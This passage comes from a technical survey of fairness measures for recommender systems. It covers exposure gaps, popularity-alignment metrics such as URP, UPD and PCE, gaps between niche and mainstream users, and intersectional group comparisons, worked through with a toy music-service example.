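For example, a system might put a blue item first and orange items second and third for an active user. It has less data on a casual user and ranks everything relevant to them lower, with blue items sixth and seventh and an orange item eighth. Most of the blue items are relevant to the casual user, so that user's poorer rankings worsen blue's average. The average can also shift when one colour appeals mainly to people with broad interests, because many relevant items then compete for the same few places.

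Prost and colleagues found the same reversal in a real recommender. One group of items had less exposure overall, but more among users with similar characteristics. In 160 simulations, reweighting users so that both item groups had a similar audience recovered the per-user gap fairly well. The estimate was off by 0.9 percentage points on average, compared with 4.0 for the overall gap.

A comparison between men and women could go wrong in a similar way, for example if one gender included more newcomers to a job site and the site showed newcomers fewer managerial posts. Comparing similar users, as in the Mehrotra study, would help find the cause.

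### Jobs and films

The argument for equal exposure is strongest when not seeing an item means missing an opportunity, such as a job. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) cites two audits of job adverts. Datta and others found that women received fewer online adverts for well-paid jobs than equally qualified men, and Imana and others found that companies with similar jobs reached men and women at different rates. Comparing people with equal qualifications, or jobs of the same kind, rules out some non-discriminatory explanations for these differences.

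Relying on past behaviour is also a problem because people can't click on jobs they have never seen. The log makes them look uninterested, so a recommender that learns from it keeps hiding those jobs. In the simulation by Taturyan and colleagues, men and women wanted the same jobs, and unrecorded interests were enough to create the gaps between them.

An exposure gap between user groups can arise when a recommender serves their preferences well. If a film service shows more romance to people who like romance, and more of those people are women, women will see more romance than men. Do and colleagues point out that requiring every group to see the same distribution of items ignores differences that match what users prefer. *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations* (Krause, Göritz and Gratz, 2025) reports a user study in which women rated gender-biased recommendations significantly higher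 than de-biased ones, while men showed no preference. These ratings are evidence of what people enjoy, but not of whether the bias is good for them.

Equalising exposure can have a real cost. Taturyan and colleagues tested a method by Kheya and colleagues that trains a recommender to give men and women similar shares of each genre. On MovieLens it did close the gap in how well romance served men and women, but it did so by halving the quality that women got from the genre. Kheya and colleagues had reported no substantial loss in overall performance, and both findings can be true, since a large loss in one genre may barely move the total. (Taturyan and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which changed the quality of each genre by less than 10%.)

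One response is to require equal exposure only for items where it matters. *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2020) applies its gender corrections to sensitive items, such as jobs and courses of study. The other response is to use one measure for all items but vary the target. For films, the target can follow each group's taste, while for jobs it can be the same for all equally qualified candidates, whatever their gender. When the groups' tastes differ, a system cannot meet both kinds of target for the same items.

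This answers the objection from taste, but people can still disagree about which target to use. Wu and colleagues warn that a target based on recorded behaviour will reflect any bias in the records. They suggest that random exposure may be a reasonable target for GG-F in some cases, so that each category gets exposure in proportion to its size in the catalogue. This has some appeal when the categories are well-paid and badly paid jobs. In the music example, it would give hits 4% of everyone's exposure, which neither group wants.

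Do and colleagues call a system fair if no user would prefer anybody else's recommendations to their own. This condition, known as envy-freeness, requires no target. System 1 passes because everyone gets the same kind of list. If listeners care only about finding their target song, System 2 fails, even though it matches group B's taste more closely. A group B listener finds the song in 8.2% of System 2's lists for group B, but would find it in 20.8% of its lists for group A.

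An auditor cannot tell from a log how much someone would have liked another person's list. Do and colleagues propose an experiment that occasionally gives users the recommendations meant for others and records how they respond, with a limit on how much worse the service may become. This is more informative than comparing exposure, but it needs the operator's cooperation. It also relies on people's current responses, so it may miss the harm to someone who has seen so few managerial jobs that she no longer considers them.

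## Popularity alignment for each group

The remaining complaint about System 1, that it gives group B too many hit songs, is about popularity alignment. A group's recommendations are aligned when they are about as popular as the songs in its listening histories. This is looser than an exposure target based on histories, because only the popularity levels have to match, not the songs.

Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, trace the idea to a 2011 method by Oh and others that re-ranked recommendations to match each user's usual taste for popular items. Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, treated it as a question of fairness between groups of users.

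### Comparing averages

Their measure starts from group average popularity (GAP). It averages the popularity of the items in each user's history, and then averages the result over the group. The same calculation on the recommendation lists gives a second number. Write $\phi(i)$ for the popularity of item $i$, $H_u$ for user $u$'s history and $L_u$ for the list:

$$\mathrm{GAP}_p(g) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{u \in g}\frac{1}{|H_u|}\sum_{i \in H_u}\phi(i), \qquad \mathrm{GAP}_r(g) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{u \in g}\frac{1}{|L_u|}\sum_{i \in L_u}\phi(i).$$

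The change in GAP is the popularity that the recommender adds, relative to where the group started:

$$\Delta\mathrm{GAP}(g) = \frac{\mathrm{GAP}_r(g) - \mathrm{GAP}_p(g)}{\mathrm{GAP}_p(g)}.$$

Group B's histories are 20% hits, so their mean popularity is $0.2 \times 12.5\% + 0.8 \times 0.5\% = 2.9\%$. System 1's lists are 80% hits, with a mean of 10.1%, so Group B's change is +248%. Group A's histories also average 10.1%, so its change is zero.

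*The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2020) reused the formula a year later under the name popularity lift. A lift of 0 means no change, and a negative lift means that the recommendations are less popular than the history. Some later authors calculate the lift for each user and then average the results, which can give a very different value.

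Guo and colleagues leave out the division. Their URP is the mean popularity of a user's recommended items minus the mean popularity of the items in the user's history:

$$\mathrm{URP}_u = \frac{1}{|L_u|}\sum_{i \in L_u}\phi(i) - \frac{1}{|H_u|}\sum_{i \in H_u}\phi(i).$$

For group B in System 1, URP is +7.2 percentage points. Lift divides the change by the group's starting level, so the two metrics can rank groups differently when their starting levels differ. Moving one group from 0.5% to 1% is a lift of 100% and a URP of 0.5 points, while moving another from 10% to 12% is a lift of 20% and a URP of 2 points.

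URP also shrinks as the catalogue grows, because each item's share of all interactions gets smaller. The largest URP gaps Guo and colleagues found between groups were 0.060 to 0.065 on MovieLens and about 0.011 on Last.fm, which has some 140,000 tracks. These must be percentage points, because MovieLens has 6,040 users and a million ratings, so no film can have much more than 0.6% of them. The smaller gap on Last.fm is therefore not good evidence that music recommenders are fairer.

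Another option is to take logarithms first, so that one enormous hit cannot dominate the average:

$$\mathrm{LogPopDiff}_u = \frac{1}{|L_u|}\sum_{i \in L_u}\log\phi(i) - \frac{1}{|H_u|}\sum_{i \in H_u}\log\phi(i).$$

Group B's log popularity difference in System 1 is 1.93 using natural logarithms, so the geometric mean popularity of the recommended songs is about 6.9 times that of the songs in the history.

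### Comparing whole distributions

User Popularity Deviation (UPD) comes from Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2021), in *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*. They sort the catalogue into a head of very popular items, a middle and a tail. For each user they work out what share of the history falls into each bin (giving more weight to items the user rated highly) and what share of the recommendations does. UPD is the distance between these two sets of shares, $P$ and $Q$, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

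$$J(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing the Multistakeholder Impact of Popularity Bias in Recommendation Through Calibration*, chose this version because it stays finite when a list contains nothing from one of the bins, which happens often with short lists.

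Two bins, hits and niche songs, are enough for the music service. For group B in System 1, $P = (0.2, 0.8)$, $Q = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $M = (0.5, 0.5)$. Both Kullback–Leibler terms equal $0.2\log_2 0.4 + 0.8\log_2 1.6 = 0.278$, so their average, the deviation, is also 0.278. With base-2 logarithms, the deviation can range from 0 to 1. Natural logarithms would give 0.193. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, is 0.527 in base 2. Papers should therefore state the logarithm base and whether they report the divergence or the distance.

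The newest measure does without fixed bins. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, call it Popularity Quantile Calibration. For each user it works as follows:

1. Choose some levels $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_m$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.
2. For each level, find the threshold $s^{(\tau_j)}$, the lowest popularity such that at least a share $\tau_j$ of the recommended items are no more popular than that.
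3. Find the share of the user's history that is no more popular than the threshold: $\hat{\tau}_j = \frac{1}{|H_u|}\sum_{i \in H_u}\mathbb{1}\{\phi(i) \le s^{(\tau_j)}\}$.
4. Plot $\hat{\tau}_j$ against $\tau_j$. If the recommendations match the history, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above it mean that the recommendations are too popular, and points below it mean that they are too obscure.
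5. For a single number, average the squared distances from the diagonal to get the popularity calibration error, $\mathrm{PCE}_u = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j(\tau_j - \hat{\tau}_j)^2$.

System 1 gives a group B listener one niche song and four hits. At $\tau = 0.2$ the popularity threshold is 0.5%, and 80% of the listener's history is at or below it. At every higher level the threshold is 12.5%, and the whole history is at or below it. The curve's values are therefore 0.8, 1, 1, 1, 1, well above the diagonal, and the PCE is 0.184.

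The table puts the measures side by side, with PCE at those five levels. Group A's results are the same in both systems.

| | Group A | Group B, System 1 | Group B, System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean popularity of histories | 10.1% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Mean popularity of lists | 10.1% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| URP | 0 | +7.2 points | 0 |
| Change in GAP (popularity lift) | 0 | +248% | 0 |
| Log popularity difference | 0 | 1.93 | 0 |
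| UPD | 0 | 0.278 | 0 |
| PCE | 0.112 | 0.184 | 0.112 |

PCE is the exception in the last column because of ties. All hits are equally popular, so the thresholds jump from 0.5% to 12.5%, and the points fall off the diagonal even when the list and history have exactly the same mix. Comparing $\hat{\tau}_j$ with the share of the list at or below the threshold, instead of with $\tau_j$, would fix this. The PCE would then be 0 for both matched cases and 0.072 for group B in System 1. Ties are less extreme in real catalogues, but they are common among items that only a few people have chosen.

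### Cases that mislead the measures

Suppose half the listeners in a group have group B's tastes and get lists full of hits, while the other half have group A's tastes and get mostly niche lists. Every listener's recommendations are off by 7.2 points, but in opposite directions, so the group's average URP and its change in GAP are both 0. The average of the listeners' own lifts is +88%, because one half has a lift of +248% and the other −71%. UPD is 0.278 for every listener, so it does not cancel in the average.

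Guo and colleagues describe URP as an "absolute value" and treat smaller values as better, but their formula has no absolute-value signs. Under the formula as written, the best system would recommend only obscure songs. Taking the absolute value would also change comparisons between groups. If one group's recommendations are 5 points too popular and another's are 5 points too obscure, the signed gap is 10 points and the absolute gap is 0. The signed gap shows whether a system treats the groups differently, while the absolute gap shows whether it serves one group's taste worse.

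UPD has the opposite weakness, because the divergence is symmetric. Group A would also have a deviation of 0.278 if it received the lists that System 2 makes for group B. The two groups would then have the same deviation, although one would be getting too many hits and the other too few.

UPD can also mislead because it depends on where the bins are divided. If songs with more than 1% of plays count as popular, a listener whose favourites have 1.5% each and who is recommended songs with 12.5% has a deviation of 0. Another listener, who goes from songs with 0.9% to songs with 1.1%, has a deviation of 1, the maximum. Researchers also set the boundaries differently. The 2021 paper defined the head of the MovieLens catalogue as the 111 films that together collected about 20% of the ratings. *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Duijvestijn and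 Mourabet, 2023) used the top 20% of films, which is more than 700.

Average popularity is misleading for people who like both hits and niche songs. If a group B listener, who plays hits a fifth of the time and niche songs otherwise, received five songs with 2.9% of plays each, URP and lift would both be zero, even though the list contained neither hits nor niche songs. The log popularity difference would make the list look about three times as popular as the history, because the history's few hits count for less on a log scale.

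Schirmer and colleagues require these measures to show direction, register small differences, detect differences in spread, work across datasets and resist outliers. In their assessment, popularity lift fails on spread and outliers, while UPD fails on direction, small differences and spread. PCE fails only on direction, which the curve shows. They also fault the log popularity difference for depending on dataset size. That seems too harsh, because doubling every item's count adds the same constant to both averages, and the constant cancels in the difference.

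They may be too favorable to PCE, which depends only on how the popularity of recommended items ranks against the history. For a group B listener, a list of songs with 0.6% of plays and a list of songs with 12.4% have the same PCE, because both levels fall between the niche songs and the hits, but their URPs are −2.3 and +9.5 points. Using ranks makes PCE robust to outliers, but also insensitive to the size of a mismatch when the history has no songs between the popularity levels being compared.

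Averaging the curves over users can bring the cancellation back. On data from Foursquare, the average curve of a standard recommender lay close to the diagonal, yet its PCE was 0.210, almost the same as the 0.211 on MovieLens, where the curve was visibly off. Opposite errors for different users probably explain much of this, though ties may contribute. (The published PCE values go up to 0.418 for the unmodified recommender. With the eleven evenly spaced levels of the published curves, the formula as printed cannot give more than 0.35, so the values are probably on another scale and should not be set beside the 0.184 above.)

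Even a perfect measure of misalignment can give a gap of zero between two badly served groups. If men and women on the music service were each split evenly between groups A and B, both would have a URP of +3.6 points under System 1. The gender gap would be zero even though half of all listeners get far too many hits, and a problem would be visible only in the groups' own scores.

Position weighting and the choice of test candidates, both discussed in earlier sections, also affect popularity alignment. None of these measures accounts for position. Weighted by exposure, with the logarithmic discount, System 2's lists for group B have an average popularity of 4.6%, which is 1.7 points above the group's history, because the one hit is ranked first. The 50-candidate test that Guo and colleagues used leaves few popular items to recommend. Applied to System 1, it would change group B's URP from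 +7.2 to +2.4 points and group A's from 0 to −4.0, so a system that matches group A's taste exactly would appear to recommend it too few hits.

### Niche and mainstream users

Most of the evidence compares groups defined by taste. In 2019, Abdollahpouri and colleagues used the million ratings in MovieLens and counted the top fifth of films as popular. The fifth of users with the smallest share of popular films in their histories were the niche group, and the fifth with the largest share were the blockbuster group. The researchers tuned four algorithms to similar precision and added two simple ones, one that recommended the most popular films and one that recommended random films. The niche group had the largest change in GAP with every algorithm.

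Their 2020 study divided users into tenths by the average popularity of the items they had rated, and also used data from Yahoo Movies. The table gives the popularity lift for the top and bottom tenths.

| | MovieLens, most niche | MovieLens, most mainstream | Yahoo, most niche | Yahoo, most mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | 15.7 | 0.56 | 15.1 | −0.25 |
| ItemKNN | 12.2 | 0.46 | 11.6 | −0.26 |
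| UserKNN | 9.2 | 0.35 | 5.7 | −0.31 |
| BMF | 10.6 | 0.09 | 3.1 | −0.87 |
| SVD++ | 7.1 | −0.09 | 2.0 | −0.84 |

A lift of 12.2 means that the recommendations were about 13 times as popular as the items in the users' histories. The recommendations also matched users' usual genres less well for the most niche users than for mainstream users.

Part of this pattern comes from how lift is calculated. If everyone gets the same list, the users with the least popular histories must have the highest lift. On the music service, a list of only hits would raise average popularity by 24% for group A and 331% for group B. Group A's lift could never exceed 24%, because no song is more popular than a hit. Even random recommendations gave the niche group the highest change in GAP.

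It is more useful to measure how much of the mismatch an algorithm removes compared with recommending the most popular films to everyone. On MovieLens, ItemKNN lowered the niche tenth's lift only from 15.7 to 12.2, while SVD++ halved it. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference in any simple way. SVD++ was much less precise than ItemKNN on MovieLens (0.122 against 0.223) but more precise on Yahoo Movies (0.2 against 0.127).

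A shortage of data doesn't explain it either, at least for films. Niche users in MovieLens had rated more films than blockbuster users, so the recommender had more data on them. Mansoury and colleagues tested two other explanations on the same dataset. Lift was higher for users whose histories mixed popular and unpopular films, and niche users had the most mixed histories. When users were regrouped by the popularity of the genres they liked, the differences in lift and UPD between groups disappeared. This is expected, since a taste for popular genres was not correlated with a taste for popular films.

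Other domains show the same pattern. For Foursquare users who prefer little-visited places, one method in *Exploring the Effect of Context-Awareness and Popularity Calibration on Popularity Bias* (2025) recommended places more than ten times as popular as those in their profiles. *A Study on Accuracy, Miscalibration, and Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2023) found across three domains that groups with inconsistent recommendations, in genre and in popularity, generally had lower accuracy too. In *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, relaxing the privacy protection led models to recommend more popular items to niche users.

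Schirmer and colleagues found something different with a newer type of model, a sequential recommender built on a transformer. On two MovieLens datasets and on beer ratings, its recommendations were on average slightly *less* popular than users' histories. At the median of the recommendations, the curve stood at about 0.45 instead of 0.5. Their lists had 100 items where the earlier studies used ten, and a longer list reaches further into the catalogue, so the model may not be the whole reason. The recommendations were also too concentrated around the middle, with too few items at the extremes. These results average over all users, so they don't tell us whether niche users were still getting recommendations that were too popular. (The same paper proposes a correction, SPREE, that adjusts each user's recommendations towards that user's own level.)

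### Women and men

Groups defined by a sensitive attribute have received less study. *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) reports that women in MovieLens had a higher popularity lift than men and received recommendations that matched their genre preferences less well.

Lesota and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, tested seven algorithms on LFM-2b, a large collection of Last.fm listening records. They argued that comparing means or medians was too crude, so they compared the popularity distributions in more detail. Most of the algorithms intensified popularity bias for female users. Algorithms with less of this bias did not necessarily have worse NDCG.

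Neither result shows that gender itself is the cause. If women's histories contain fewer popular items than men's, a recommender that favours popular items will give women a higher lift even without using gender, just as System 1 does with age. Comparing men and women whose histories contain equally popular items would separate the two explanations. If the gap disappeared in that comparison, the remedy would be to serve all users with niche tastes better. Women would still experience the gap overall, which may matter under anti-discrimination law whatever the mechanism.

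Guo and colleagues report gaps for finer groups, including combinations of age, gender and nationality on Last.fm. The gaps hardly varied between models, with the largest URP gap between 0.0113 and 0.0115 for all four. The most likely reason is that all four models recommend songs of similar popularity, so the gap mostly reflects differences between the groups' histories. Reporting $\mathrm{GAP}_p$ and $\mathrm{GAP}_r$ separately for each group would show whether this is right.

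### Is the history the right target?

Every measure in this section treats the user's history as correct. The argument for this extends a 2018 proposal by Harald Steck, who reasoned that someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get recommendations in about the same proportions. Abdollahpouri and colleagues apply it to popularity in their second 2020 paper. In their example, a user who has liked two popular films and two that are not popular should get one of each if the system recommends two films. They explicitly assume that the four films represent the scope of the user's interest. The argument also depends on that interest being stable and worth matching.

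As with jobs, people can only choose what they come across. Mansoury and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which biased recommendations enter users' profiles and the bias grows. The loop also makes a biased system look better. Suppose a group B listener accepts System 1's suggestions until they make up half of the listener's history. It is then 50% hits, with a mean popularity of 6.5%, and System 1's URP falls from +7.2 to +3.6 points even though its lists have not changed. An operator could reduce this effect by counting only songs that listeners searched for themselves, though searches also reflect what people have already heard.

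In domains where people rarely repeat a choice, the popularity of the items in a user's history also depends on how much they have consumed. There are few very popular films, so even a blockbuster fan eventually runs out of them. Abdollahpouri and colleagues found in 2019 that the more films a user had rated, the lower the average popularity of those films was. Someone who has seen every blockbuster may look like a niche user even though they would be eager to see the next one.

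Short histories add noise to individual lifts, which biases their average upward. Take a listener with group B's true taste and a history of only ten plays. The history contains two hits on average, but the chance of exactly two is only 30%, and the chance of none is 11%. Suppose a system matches the true taste perfectly by recommending 20% hits. A listener with no hits in the history then has a lift of +480%, and the average lift across many listeners with ten-play histories is +59%. $\Delta\mathrm{GAP}$ removes this bias in large groups because it divides the group's averages, and UPD is only about 0.02 for these listeners. Averaging lifts user by user could therefore be enough to make a group with many newcomers look badly served.

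Users' tastes also change, and Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that old preferences may no longer be relevant. They describe methods that give recent choices more weight or predict how a user's preferences will change. New users may have no history to match. An evaluator could also compare the recommendations with the hidden test items instead of the history, since those are often the user's latest choices, but if each user has only one hidden item, this would work only for groups.

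Even a stable, well-measured preference may not be the best guide for recommendations. Some people want to hear what is trending, and matching a reader's past taste could suppress an important news story. Someone with narrow interests would get an equally narrow list. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach warn that calibration on job sites could help reduce an existing bias or preserve it. Popularity is also only one aspect of taste. Abdollahpouri and colleagues note that a documentary and a film noir may both be unpopular, but a user may like only one of them.

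A more modest defence of the history does not need it to be ideal. Abdollahpouri and colleagues argued in *The Connection Between Popularity Bias, Calibration, and Fairness in Recommendation* that poor calibration for everybody may mean that an algorithm personalises badly, while much worse calibration for some groups than for others may indicate unfair treatment. On this view the history is a common yardstick, and its errors matter less as long as they affect all groups alike. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that histories are noisy, provided the groups have histories of similar length. It is a weaker reply to the feedback loop objection, because a recommender that leans towards hits distorts group B's histories much more than group A's, which hides the gap the analyst wants to find.

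### Do users notice?

Popularity alignment measures would matter less to users if people could not tell aligned recommendations from misaligned ones, though they might still matter to artists. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach found 53 papers on calibrated recommendations, only five of which involved human participants.

One of the five directly tests the computed measure. In 2023 Lesota and others showed 56 people five personalised lists of ten music recommendations, each produced by a different algorithm, and asked them to judge the popularity bias of each list. The researchers compared these judgments with the Jensen–Shannon distance between each participant's history and the list. According to the survey, participants generally perceived significant differences between algorithms when asked about a mismatch with their own taste. An earlier study by Ferwerda and others reached a different conclusion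 about perceived popularity bias. Both findings could hold if people notice when a list departs from what they usually play but not how popular it is overall. However, the sample was small, and asking participants about popularity may have drawn their attention to something they would otherwise have missed.

Later studies are less encouraging. Ungruh and others had 40 Spotify users complete listening sessions and pick songs to add to a playlist. The degree of popularity bias affected which songs they chose but had no significant effect on their satisfaction, and they noticed differences in popularity with only one of the two calibration methods. In a study of film recommendations with 500 participants, Alves and others found that people noticed the adjustment for fairness only when an explanation pointed it out. The survey cites both this study and Lesota's as evidence that users need a label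 before they perceive a list as calibrated, which seems inconsistent with its earlier account of Lesota's study.

Calibrating the lists did not make people like them less, which counts in favour of alignment in one respect, but this is little evidence that misalignment harms anyone in the short run. Someone who gets too many hits may enjoy each of them and still never hear the niche songs that would have suited them better, and a study of a single session would not detect that loss. The one field test in the survey, by Klimashevskaia and others, promoted less popular items on a live service without reducing users' click rate. Such tests usually last only a few weeks, and the researchers had trouble deciding how to separate popular from unpopular items. With some thresholds, calibration may change the lists too little to measurably affect behaviour.

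## Combining several attributes into one score

Most of the comparisons so far group users by one attribute at a time. But a service can serve women and men equally well, and older and younger people equally well, while serving older women badly. To detect such disparities, researchers form intersectional groups, whose members share a value on every attribute. If $X_1, \ldots, X_l$ are the sets of values that $l$ attributes can take, each element of the product $X_1 \times \cdots \times X_l$ defines a group, and each user belongs to exactly one group.

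Some combinations of attributes may have no members. Rampisela and colleagues sorted Last.fm listeners by gender, three age bands and five world regions, which makes 30 combinations. Only 29 appear in the results, because the test set has no woman aged 50 or over from Oceania.

### Gaps that cancel

Suppose a music service has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men, with these MRRs:

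| | Younger | Older | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Men | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The gender gap and the age gap are both zero, but the largest gap among the four intersectional groups is 0.20, and half the listeners score three times as high as the other half. System 1 could produce these scores with its identical lists if younger women and older men wanted a hit 57% of the time and everyone else wanted one 19% of the time.

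This problem is usually called fairness gerrymandering, a term from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017). The paper gives the example of a classifier that approves only black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, it approves half of each gender and half of each race, but no black women. The term covers accidental cases as well as deliberate concealment.

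Exact cancellation requires an unlikely combination of scores and group sizes, but partial cancellation happens more easily. If younger women made up three quarters of the women in the table, the gender gap would be 0.05, only a quarter of the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation*, found a case of this in MovieLens by crossing users' gender with film genre. They kept only children's and horror films, trained a standard recommender five times, and measured what share of each user's hidden films appeared in the top 20. Women and men scored almost the same overall, 0.507 and 0.502. But women scored 0.522 on children's films and 0.413 on horror, while men scored 0.467 and 0.481. A method designed to equalise user groups left women's score on horror at 0.412. (Wang and colleagues chose the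 two genres as an illustration, so the difference may be larger than for a typical pair.)

If all the intersectional groups score the same, no single attribute can show a gap. The average for women, for example, is a weighted average of the scores of the groups of women, so it must lie within their range. For the same reason, dividing groups more finely cannot shrink the largest gap.

Fairness comparisons can become meaningless if any set of users can count as a group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier could be accused of unfairness to the people it misclassified, so they consider only groups that a rule based on protected attributes can describe. A recommender likewise scores zero for the "group" of users whose target it missed.

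Those rules may leave some attributes open, as in "women who work, of any age". The MovieLens data that Guo and colleagues used has 2 genders, 7 age bands and 21 occupations, which gives 294 full combinations, or 528 groups if each attribute may also be left open. The extra 234 groups cannot widen the largest gap, by the averaging argument above. They matter in the measure Kearns and colleagues use, which multiplies each group's departure from the overall rate by its share of the population, so a moderate disadvantage for all women can count for more than a severe one for a handful of people. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a violation is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning algorithms can often find one in practice.

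### What the summaries reward

Once the groups are fixed, their averages $\bar{s}_1, \ldots, \bar{s}_m$ still have to become one number. Let $\mu$ be the plain average of the group averages, with each group counting once. Five common summaries are the largest group gap (UF), the standard deviation (SD), the mean pairwise difference (MPD), the Gini index and the coefficient of variation (CV):

$$\mathrm{UF} = \max_{g,h}\left|\bar{s}_g - \bar{s}_h\right|, \qquad \mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_g(\bar{s}_g-\mu)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{MPD} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{g<h}\left|\bar{s}_g-\bar{s}_h\right|,$$

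$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{1}{m^2\mu}\sum_{g<h}\left|\bar{s}_g-\bar{s}_h\right|, \qquad \mathrm{CV} = \frac{\mathrm{SD}}{\mu}.$$

A sixth measure, the worst quarter, is the average value for groups at or below the first quartile, and higher is better. The table shows all six measures for the example and four variations on it.

| | Example: 0.30, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | Every group gains 0.10 | Every score halves | One group neglected: 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 | One group favoured: 0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
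|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap (UF) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Mean pairwise difference | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.346 | 0.577 |
| Worst quarter | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

(The formula for the mean pairwise difference in Rampisela's thesis gives half the value shown, but the published results fit the version above.)

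The largest gap depends only on the highest- and lowest-scoring groups, so the scores in between can change without affecting it. But it shows an engineer which two groups to look at. The standard deviation and the mean pairwise difference use every group, and the standard deviation gives more weight to scores far from the average. Neither distinguishes a service that neglects one group of four from one that favours one group and neglects the other three.

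Those three summaries are absolute, so they improve when every score halves, although nobody is better off. The Gini index and the coefficient of variation are relative because both divide by the average. They stay the same when every score halves and improve when every group gains the same amount. The worst quarter is the only one of the six that levelling down cannot improve, but it doesn't measure disparity, since it is unaffected by how far ahead the best-served groups are.

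None of the six accounts for group size. The Last.fm groups that Rampisela and colleagues compared range from one listener to 4,260, and each counts once. This keeps an average from hiding how minorities fare, but it also lets groups of one or two people, whose scores are mostly due to chance, determine the result.

Three other measures in their study do use group sizes, with varying success. The F-statistic divides the variance between groups by the variance within them, adjusting for the number of users and groups. It is a test of whether the groups differ at all, so it grows with the amount of data even when the gaps stay the same. If the listeners in the example either find their target in first place or miss it, F is about 9 with 100 listeners per group and about 89 with 1,000.

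The Kullback–Leibler measure, in the version Rampisela used, is zero, meaning fair, when group averages are proportional to group sizes. This is a strange ideal for recommendation quality. If nine users in ten belong to one group and both groups have an MRR of 0.20, the measure is 0.74. It would reach zero only if the larger group's MRR were nine times the smaller group's. The Atkinson index, which comes from research on income inequality, weights groups by size more sensibly. It comes up again below, in the discussion of differences within groups.

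The remaining measure, generalised cross-entropy, compares the groups' shares of the total score with equal shares and ignores size. It is 0.167 in the example, but it becomes very large when any group scores zero. On the Last.fm data, each group that scores zero adds about 113, so a model's published score of 338.8 mostly reflects the three of the 29 groups that received nothing relevant.

### Finding the extreme groups

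Guo and colleagues built their testing tool around the largest gap. They applied it to five metrics: AUC, MRR, NDCG, the popularity metric URP, and URD, which measures the variety in a list as one minus the average similarity between its items. They tested four recommenders (Wide&Deep, DeepFM, DCN and FGCNN) on four datasets:

| Dataset | Users | Attributes | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 6,040 | gender, age, occupation | 294 |
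| LFM360K (music) | 260,000 | gender, age, nationality | 53,058 |
| BlackFriday (shop sales) | 5,889 | gender, age, occupation, city category, years in the city, marital status | 8,820 |
| Amazon electronics | 175,878 | number of purchases, total spending, highest price paid | 1,000 |

The Amazon data contains no personal details, so its "sensitive attributes" are spending habits, each divided into ten levels. A gap between big and small spenders may matter to a shop, but it is a different kind of concern from a gap between women and men.

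To avoid scoring every group, the tool uses particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on the movement of flocks. Each particle is a point whose coordinates stand for a group, so that (0, 30, 9) means male, aged 30 and a doctor. The search runs in four steps:

1. Scatter two swarms of particles over the possible groups, choosing each attribute's values about as often as they occur among the users.
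2. Compute the average score of the group at each particle's position, and store it so that no group needs scoring twice.
3. Move each particle towards the best position it has found and the best position found so far by the search, with some random movement to keep it from getting stuck.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds. One swarm looks for the highest-scoring group and the other for the lowest, and the difference between their results is the estimated gap.

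On average the search found between 92% and 97% of the true gap, depending on the dataset. On LFM360K it took about 35 minutes for Wide&Deep, while an exhaustive check took four and a half hours. The search can miss an extreme group but cannot overstate the gap, so its errors make systems look fairer than they are. These errors can also reverse which of two systems has the smaller gap. On BlackFriday the exhaustive check found a smaller MRR gap for DeepFM than for DCN (0.701 against 0.750), but the search found a smaller gap for DCN (0.651 against 0.667).

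The case for such a search is weaker than the timings suggest. Each user belongs to one full combination of attributes, so once every user has a score, a single pass through the users gives the average of every non-empty group. Searching saves time mainly when scoring the users takes a lot of computation. Treating occupations as coordinates is also awkward, because occupation 9 is no closer to occupation 10 than to occupation 2.

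For Wide&Deep on MovieLens, the MRR gap between men and women was 0.016. It rose to 0.100 when Guo and colleagues also divided users by age, and to 0.482 when they added occupation. On BlackFriday, it rose from 0.035 with gender alone to 0.815 with all six attributes.

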